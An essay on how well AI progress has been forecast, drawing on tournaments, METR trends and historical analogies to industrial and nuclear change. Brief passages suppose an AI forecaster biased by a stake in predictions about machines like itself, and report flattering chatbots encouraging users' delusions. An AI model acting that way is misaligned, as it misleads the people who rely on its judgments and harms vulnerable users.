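In forecasting tournaments, people assign probabilities to possible answers to precise questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. It gave them 172 questions, on subjects from AI to nuclear war, and let them try to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions to be settled. Four of these concerned what AI could do, and the table shows the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes.

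| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and experts had 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

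An event with a 2.3 percent chance happens about once in 43 times. If the four questions had been independent, the chance of all four turning out as they did would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' estimates. But language models improved faster than people expected, which affected all four questions, so the results show one big error about AI rather than four separate ones.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

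Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no good evidence that it beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple rules predict well.

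The most discouraging result for Vinge's question is that forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. In 2022 the median AI expert gave about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 percent. Short-run accuracy scores don't help us choose between these estimates.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

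### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within about a year. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all are true is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. It is better to judge the story by whether events are happening earlier or later than it predicted.

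In early 2026 the scenario's forecasters graded its predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their previous forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance.

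They then moved their forecasts earlier. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, the whole team thought this would probably happen in 2027. As recently as February, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had used a simplified version of the team's model to predict nearly complete automation of AI research around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

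The new dates depend heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if overall progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reason for a large change in forecast.

The *AI 2027* scenario looks far too fast by another measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks their AI systems complete in actual use. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as the real ones at either company. Both assessments could be right, because AI might speed up research by doing huge numbers of short tasks well before it can do a year-long project alone.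 In that case, the scenario would be wrong about how research speeds up, even if it were right about when.

### Extending a line

The best-known trend in AI is METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI agent should complete successfully half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job, because real jobs are messier than the tests and depend on background knowledge. It also notes that such an agent usually finishes an eight-hour task much faster than a person would.

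If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D days, then after t days it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

The doubling time, D, is hard to choose because it depends on the period used to estimate it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. It also estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A forecaster starting from that estimate would have predicted a horizon of about 19, 37 or 92 hours for November 2026, depending on which doubling time they used.

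Even the lowest of these forecasts was hard to check. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

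METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could more than double or halve the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

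A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up between them may only reflect models passing through the range where the horizon is easier to extend.

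Some people who expected faster growth were wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI-safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps even an eight-hour horizon by August. METR estimated that GPT-5, the leading model that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. He therefore made his forecast more conservative.

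### When the line bends

A second trend is in "pretraining loss", which measures how well a language model predicts text. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You show the model the first three words, look up the probability it gives to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of one half gives 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these values over many words, or pieces of words, so a lower loss means better predictions.

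*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

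Extending the first line would have predicted a fall of about 0.017 between February and November. On the second line, the fall was about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Nothing in the early data indicated this change. Forecasters usually calculate an extrapolation's margin of error from how far past points lie from the line, which leaves out the chance that the slope will change.

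The break also makes the next forecast harder. Extending the new line for two years gives a further fall of 0.31, while returning to the old slope gives 0.04. Choosing between them requires knowing why the line bent, and people disagree about that. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of saved-up human research at once. If so, the fast fall should end when OpenAI has caught up. The points so far also fit the explanation that AI's own contribution to research caused the break, in which case the line could get steeper still.

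The break may also be smaller than it looks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's estimate of the acceleration as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. METR finds a less clear acceleration in the loss of Anthropic's models and no matching break in two indexes that combine many tests of ability.

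Those indexes sped up in 2024, while the loss was nearly flat. That year OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of ability and o3 scored 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. A forecaster would have needed to track both the loss and the indexes to catch this acceleration and the one in 2026, which the indexes did not show.

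A trend can also break at different times for different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled only in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, and a forecaster who mistook the two speedups for successive doublings of the whole field's speed would expect progress to be twice as fast as it is.

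Even knowing a model's future loss wouldn't be enough to predict its specific abilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's general strength after its first stage of training. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Genewein and colleagues also note that the formulas linking computing power to performance have worked very well over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes break down.

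The tournament showed that extending a trend is hard to beat on ordinary questions. This method does worst when something new changes the trend, as an intelligence explosion would.

### Machines that forecast

People might be able to see further ahead by using AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests language models on questions about real events whose answers nobody knows yet, so the models can't have learned them in training. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compare its results with two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on the benchmark, where lower is better, and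 the best model had 0.101. If the trend continued, the best model would match the superforecasters in about November 2026.

The institute has since announced that several models are "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep answering new questions. The institute has to estimate how the humans would have done on the new questions, and the estimate gets less reliable over time. "Indistinguishable" is also weaker than "equal", since almost any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable on a small enough set of questions.

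The institute's later panel surveys 339 experts about once a month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), so it can collect scores faster than a tournament that waits until 2030. In February 2026 the institute published a round that included superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's summary of those views as "bullish".

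The best evidence would come from people and machines answering the same questions at the same time, as they do in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that the very best humans were still slightly ahead but would lose their lead in about six months. A few top forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the machines. Cowen's guess therefore looks far better than Silver's.

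Whether AI will far surpass the best human forecasters is an open question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that AI will level off just above the best humans if they are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict about world events, and will otherwise improve until it is far ahead. Each possibility probably holds for some events. A machine could read every company's accounts before forecasting a bankruptcy, but no amount of reading would let it predict a pinball's path past the twelfth bounce.

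A machine that forecast much better than people would extend their foresight even if they couldn't follow its reasoning, just as most people use weather forecasts without knowing how they are made. People would trust it because of its record. But forecasting contests like these cover elections, prices and wars over the next few weeks or months, and a good record on such questions is weak evidence that the machine could forecast a world that machines have transformed. It might also have a stake in the answer to questions about what machines like itself will do.

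### Capabilities and consequences

Nearly all the AI forecasts that anyone has scored are about what AI can do. Early forecasters expected too much too soon. Since about 2016, forecasters in surveys and tournaments have made their largest errors by underestimating progress, though the boldest forecasters have sometimes overestimated it.

Far fewer people have made checkable forecasts about AI's effects on society. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, famously said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was partly right about AI's abilities, since it learned to read some kinds of scans as well as specialists. But he was wrong about the need for radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more of them than in 2016. Hospitals ordered more scans, and radiologists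 also talk to patients and other doctors.

Many other forecasts of this kind are too vague to score. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They didn't say how many of those jobs would disappear, so almost any level of employment is consistent with their estimate.

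Even precise forecasts of social change can take a long time to resolve. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) mentions winning a bet about self-driving cars that he made with a friend in 2010 and that took 16 years to settle. The 2022 tournament asked what share of people in rich countries will be working or looking for work in 2030, and how much of the American economy will consist of software and information services. Until those answers are known, the record on social consequences consists mostly of single cases like Hinton's, from which nobody can calculate a meaningful Brier score.

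## How did societies take in earlier changes that nobody had foreseen?

People have scored forecasts about social change for only a few years, but historians can study centuries of the change itself. Some writers who have studied that history think humanity has already been through a singularity and got used to it.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, says that the singularity already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi finds that the long nineteenth century had every feature people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to extrapolate it. Daily life changed so much that it disoriented people. Markets and bureaucracies grew into "vast, inhuman distributed systems" that process information and control what people do. Shalizi doesn't think these systems are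 intelligent as we experience intelligence, but they calculate constantly and draw in more and more of the world. The economic historian Brad DeLong has taken up the idea, though he dates the singularity from 1750 to 2010. He points out that even in the oldest professions, the working day has changed almost beyond recognition.

Damien Sullivan had made a similar argument in 1998, in the email discussion that followed Hanson's symposium. Vinge had compared future minds that merge and split to companies. Sullivan replied that existing companies can already do what no single mind could. Nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, he noted, yet firms build them. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions using far more prior work than one mind could do. In the 1960s, firms and agencies joined into one enormous organization to send people to the Moon, then returned to other business.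 Sullivan conceded that if people linked their brains and merged into a shared pool of thought, novelists couldn't imagine the result, though an economist might notice only a modest rise in national income.

In *The Singularity*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, the novelist Bruce Sterling (2004) identified three earlier events that resembled a singularity: the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. He said that LSD felt world-changing and then mostly went away, while the bomb did change the world but became one more problem among many. Sterling expected people living after a singularity to find most things banal. Vinge had written that without superhuman intelligence, we would only get a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed, and Sterling thought this described his own time very well.

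A society can absorb a change it did not foresee and cannot explain by getting used to it and building institutions that cope with it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines began pumping water out of mines in 1712, and mine owners had long been used to them by 1824, when Sadi Carnot worked out what limits an engine's efficiency.

### The growth that had to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of their time, lived through the start of the industrial revolution. According to the historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, all three dismissed the possibility of such a thing. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

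1. Producing anything takes labor, capital and land.
2. People can add more labor and capital, but the supply of land is fixed.
3. Almost everything comes from the land, including food, wool, leather, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron.
4. A growing economy therefore has to farm worse land, or work the good land harder, and gets less for each extra worker and each extra pound.
5. Wages and profits fall until growth stops.

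Better techniques could delay this but not prevent it. Malthus contrasted the geometric growth of an unchecked population with the arithmetic growth of its food supply (Wrigley, 2003). If the population doubles every 25 years while the food supply rises by its original amount each time, then after a century there are 16 times as many people and five times as much food.

This was a good argument that fitted all past experience. In a VoxEU article, Wrigley says that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with trees. Britain escaped this limit because it had coal, which is plant growth that built up underground over millions of years. The article gives figures for annual energy use in England and Wales, from which one can calculate coal's share.

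| Period | Energy used per year (terajoules) | Share from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

England's population rose from 3.0 million in 1561 to 16.7 million in 1851, so each person was also using far more energy.

When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, coal was therefore already supplying most of the country's energy. The three economists knew about coal, but they sorted the causes of production into land, labor and capital. They probably lacked a general concept of energy that would have let them compare a horse, a log fire and a steam engine. Physicists developed that concept in the 1840s and 1850s, after all three economists had died.

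The industrial revolution was also slow enough to miss. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) estimates that British income per person grew by 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate at which it takes about 145 years to double. Incomes had risen faster after the Black Death, because the plague left more land for each survivor. The industrial revolution was new in that income and population rose together.

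*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) shows how hard it was for people living through the Industrial Revolution to recognize it. From 1770 to 1820 the population grew by 1.13 percent a year, more than twice as fast as the old economy could have sustained without wages falling. Going by the earlier relationship between population and wages, this growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, they rose by about 12 percent. An ordinary worker would hardly have noticed a 12 percent rise over fifty years. Recognizing it as a revolution would have required national statistics and a model of what should have happened, and Britain didn't hold a census until 1801. Wrigley remarks that the man in the street in the 1790s knew there was a revolution in France, but would have been astonished to learn that he was living through a more important one.

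The classical economists saw growth happening but expected it to end. *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* argues that the changes around them almost certainly impressed them, and that growth was central to their work.

At least one contemporary, the historian Thomas Macaulay, did better. In an 1830 essay that Econlib reprints, he was answering the poet Robert Southey, who thought England was heading for destruction. Macaulay said he wasn't prophesying anything, but he imagined that in 1930 fifty million people would live in "these islands", better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day, and that every house would have machines built on "principles yet undiscovered". He added that many people would think a person who predicted this was insane.

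About 49 million people lived in the British Isles around 1930, and they were indeed much better off. Macaulay did badly on the details. He imagined farmers cultivating the top of Ben Nevis and all travel being by steam. Britain had about a million private cars in 1930. But he got the large-scale features right, and he allowed for inventions whose principles he couldn't have described.

Macaulay, who had no theory to rival Ricardo's, had noticed that things had been improving for centuries and that people in every generation had said the improvement was about to end. But predicting from past trends can fail too. Holland had also grown rich, but its income per person peaked in the 1590s and made no lasting gains for almost two centuries. A Dutch writer who reasoned as Macaulay did in 1600 would have wrongly expected growth to continue, and could not have seen the change coming from the trend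 alone.

### What the delay cost

In the meantime people had to find words for what was happening. *The Age of Revolution* (Hobsbawm, 1962) lists English words that appeared or took on their modern meanings between 1789 and 1848, including "factory", "working class", "capitalism", "scientist", "strike" and "statistics". Someone limited to the vocabulary of 1780 would have struggled to describe the ordinary news of 1848. People did not commonly call the whole process an "industrial revolution" until towards the end of the nineteenth century, as Wrigley notes in *The classical economists* (2016).

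Institutions were slow as well. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, but Parliament didn't create a factory inspectorate until 1833, in the same law that stopped most textile mills from employing children under nine. Manchester grew into the center of the cotton trade without its own member of Parliament, and got its first two in 1832. Cities also outgrew their drains and water supplies. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. Engineers of the time could have built sewers, but London's main sewer system didn't open until 1865.

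The cost in wages is harder to determine. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages rose by only 12 percent (Allen 2009, *Engels' pause*). If wages had kept pace, a worker in 1840 would have earned about 30 percent more. Over the next sixty years, wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent, so later generations received the gains that these workers had missed. Slow institutions may not have been the main reason wages lagged. In Allen's model, the new machines required a lot of capital, which came out of profits, and wages caught up once enough had accumulated.

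Crafts disputes much of this. He recalculates the rise in output per worker as 39 percent and finds that labor's share of national income hardly changed. He also cites two estimates he doesn't favor, which put the rise in real earnings at 35 and 46.5 percent instead of 12. He warns that economists who want a historical precedent for AI taking income away from workers "must look elsewhere". Nearly two centuries after the event, experts still disagree about whether ordinary workers gained much from it.

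People outside Britain suffered too. Hobsbawm records that the number of slaves in the United States rose from 700,000 in 1790 to 3.2 million in 1850, and connects this increase with the progress of industry. British mills needed cotton, and slaves grew most of it.

A good explanation of growth took longest of all. By the 1840s Karl Marx and his contemporaries could see that output was rising quickly and would probably keep rising, though they disagreed about who would benefit. But economists were still winning prizes in 2025 for explaining why growth had lasted, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025). Half the award went to Joel Mokyr, who argued that inventors could build on one another's work only once they knew why things worked, not just that they did. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model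 of how new products drive out old ones, which they published in 1992, 221 years after Arkwright opened his mill.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb arrived much faster, with the first explosion in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists split uranium. In this case physicists understood the device before anyone had seen one work, and some foresaw its effect on politics. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck told the American government that using the bomb without warning would set off an arms race. They thought other countries could overcome America's lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. The CIA's forecast was less accurate. Three weeks after the test, before its analysts had learned of it, the agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

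The Franck committee's foresight was excellent, but it didn't prevent the arms race, because the government went ahead anyway.

In 1945 people had no way of thinking about war between countries that could destroy each other. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on it would have to be to avert them. Having a bomb turned out not to be enough to deter an enemy. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, noticed that most American bombers could be on the ground at a few known bases when an attack came. An enemy who struck first might destroy them and escape retaliation. Each side would then have a reason to attack early in a crisis, if only because it feared the other was about to. The solution was a "second-strike" force that could survive an attack,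 such as missiles in submarines. Generals had never needed this concept before, because no earlier weapon could have ended a war between great powers within hours.

Some of the physics was also a surprise. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, which dropped radioactive ash on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers worked out their mistake soon afterwards.

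From 1945 until 1983, governments planned for nuclear war without considering its effect on the weather, which might have killed more people than the explosions. In 1983, when the world had more than 50,000 warheads, a group of scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting. Researchers still argue about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be.

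Sterling is right that the bomb has blended in, but luck may have had a lot to do with it. Wrigley calls the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 a reminder of "how close to the edge of a precipice we stood and stand". American leaders knew by then what deterrence was, but they learned only in 1992 that the Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons at the time and could have used them against an invasion. One of Nikita Khrushchev's messages during the crisis took about 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments set up a direct line in 1963.

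### Only survivors write histories

These cases show that people can absorb changes they failed to foresee, but not that anyone can foresee the next one. On that point, the examples of Smith, Malthus and Ricardo support Vinge more than they count against him. Shalizi would probably agree, since he lists failed extrapolation by geniuses among the things that make a singularity. One could reply that noticing and correcting mistakes matters more than foresight, and Britain did eventually inspect its factories and build its sewers. But people can correct a mistake only if it leaves them able to, and a nuclear war in 1962 might not have.

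The evidence is also skewed because it comes only from societies that survived. Suppose that 100 civilizations each develop ten dangerous technologies, and that each technology has a 30 percent chance of destroying the civilization that develops it. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Historians in the three or so surviving civilizations will all correctly report that their people have absorbed every new technology so far, but that record would not be a good reason to feel safe about the eleventh.

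Defenders can reply that most failures do leave evidence. When a single society collapses, its neighbors remember it and archaeologists find its remains. Only a disaster that killed everyone would go unrecorded, and if new technologies often came close to causing one, history should contain many smaller disasters and near misses. This reply is good for most of history but weaker for the years since 1945, which contain several near misses.

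Many societies did not absorb the industrial revolution, because outsiders forced it on them. Hobsbawm describes how old empires "capitulated and collapsed" before the merchants, steam engines and guns of the West. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when British colonists arrived in 1803. In the 1820s sheep farmers selling wool to British mills took over the Aboriginal people's hunting grounds. By 1847, after years of war, disease and exile, only 47 people were left at the settlement where the colonists had confined the survivors. Descendants of other Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today. When people say that "humanity" absorbed the change, they are averaging over groups with very different fates.

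The best answer to this is that the victims usually could understand what was happening to them, and often learned to use the same techniques. Hobsbawm dates the first signs of this to the 1830s, when reformers in the Ottoman Empire and Muhammad Ali in Egypt began adopting Western techniques to resist the West. Japan went further. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia in an industrial war. Anyone who had the chance to study the newcomers' ideas could understand them. But a group could understand the threat perfectly and still lose. The Tasmanians quickly learned what guns could do, but they lacked numbers and weapons of their own.

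### Who was doing the inventing

In each of these cases, the people trying to understand the change had the same kind of brain as the people causing it. An Egyptian engineer could learn to build a cotton mill because another human, an English engineer, had designed it. Vinge thought this similarity was decisive. In 1998 he accepted that the human mind was flexible enough to cope with past technological horizons. But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and said that events after their arrival are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

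Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on how people read the history of technology than on technical facts. Here the two sides largely agree on what happened in the nineteenth century but disagree about whether anything in it counts as a superhuman agent. Shalizi and Sullivan reply that if markets and large organizations already do what no person can, humans haven't been the most capable agents for a long time. A market sets millions of prices using information that nobody could collect in one place. People have lived with such systems for generations, and economists can predict some of what they do.

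Markets and firms are an imperfect comparison for superintelligence because they are made of people. No one understands the whole of a Boeing 747, but each part has an engineer who understands it and can explain it to a colleague. If a superintelligence designed an aircraft, people might have only the superintelligence to ask about the wing. A government investigating a bank can question the staff and read their emails. Markets and firms also can't work much faster than the people in them, except where computers now do the trading.

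The living cell would be a better example for defenders than the market, because no human designed it and there is nobody inside to question. It is far more complicated than an airliner, yet biologists have worked out how it stores and copies its instructions and can now edit them. So people can learn a great deal about a complex system that no human mind produced. But the basic machinery of a cell is billions of years old and did not change while biologists studied it, so what they learned in 1953 was still true when their students used it.

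The industrial revolution also happened slowly enough for people to make sense of it. Marx's generation could study factories that still worked much like those of their parents' time, and a concept such as "working class" stayed useful for more than a century. It is therefore reasonable to expect that people could understand another change of this kind afterwards, given decades. If a change as large as the industrial revolution came every ten years, and economists still needed 221 years to explain each one, another 22 would arrive before they had explained the first. AI might shorten the delay, as it has for some proofs in mathematics, though an economy, unlike a proof, changes while people study it.

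## Would slow adoption keep the changes understandable?

People had time to make sense of the industrial revolution because it took generations. AI might spread slowly too, even if a superintelligence appeared overnight. If so, people could study each change before the next one arrived.

At Hanson's 1998 symposium, Max More argued that a superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," with gradual effects even if the superintelligence arrived suddenly.

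Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a new drug takes ten years to develop, four for research at a desk and six for clinical trials, permits and building a factory. A superintelligence that did the desk work instantly would still need six years, so it would be only 1.7 times as fast. In general, if AI does part of the work k times as fast but can't speed up the remaining share f, the whole project goes

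S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

times as fast. However large k gets, S stays below 1/f. For the project to go ten times as fast, the part that AI can't speed up must take less than a tenth of the original time.

Friction limits how soon each project can finish, but not how many can run at once. Given enough patients and clinics, a superintelligence could start developing a thousand drugs at the same time. None would arrive for six years, and then all thousand would arrive together.

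The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the argument mathematically for the same symposium, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". If you keep pushing a swing in time with its motion, the simplest equation predicts it will go higher without limit. With a term for air resistance, the predicted height levels off. But Benford also thought a small group might pass beyond everyone else's conceptual horizon. The group would still meet resistance when it needed power, supplies or protection from "outraged humanity". Such resistance limits what a superior mind can do to the world, but it doesn't make the mind's thoughts easier to understand.

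### How factories took up electricity

The economic historian Paul David gave the friction argument its best-known example, electric motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) returns to David's earlier study of electric motors. Their delayed effect on productivity had not caused the same puzzlement because the delay had ended long before.

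Thomas Edison's first central generating stations date from 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors provided less than 0.5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Electricity's share rose from about 5 percent in 1899 to 11 percent in 1904, and passed 50 percent only in the 1920s.

Factory owners were slow to adopt electric motors because the motors were of limited use in buildings designed for steam. As History News Network explains, one huge steam engine drove a whole factory through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around it. At first, many replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them put up lighter buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing output relative to labor and capital had grown by less than 1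 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5 percent a year.

Slow adoption made part of this predictable. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a constant factor each year. Between 1899 and 1904, the ratio of electric to other power in factories grew about 2.3-fold, from 5:95 to 11:89. A forecaster who extended that curve would have expected electricity to reach half of factory power around 1916, a few years too early. But the forecaster could not have used the curve to predict that factories would change shape.

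David thought computers were following a similar path. By his figures, they provided 4.9 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990, roughly where electricity had been in factories around 1900. He warned that such transitions typically take decades because they require new skills, forms of organization, laws and habits as well as new machines.

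The delays may be getting shorter, though. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compared computing with steam in Britain and electricity in America, and found that computing's contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. According to an IMF article (2025), steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required rebuilding production lines, and computers required changing how offices run. Changing an office is usually quicker than rebuilding a factory.

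### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on what people do with it, and they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organizations have to adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

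"AI as Normal Technology" does not claim to see very far ahead. It argues that at the start of the industrial revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be better able to look further ahead once the world they describe has arrived.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that even slow effects are not easy to predict. It points out that the social effects of cars and social media came from complicated interactions between people and machines, which nobody could have worked out from the technology alone. With chatbots, most observers did not expect so many people to take up AI companions, or some users to develop delusions that a flattering chatbot encouraged. The widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened.

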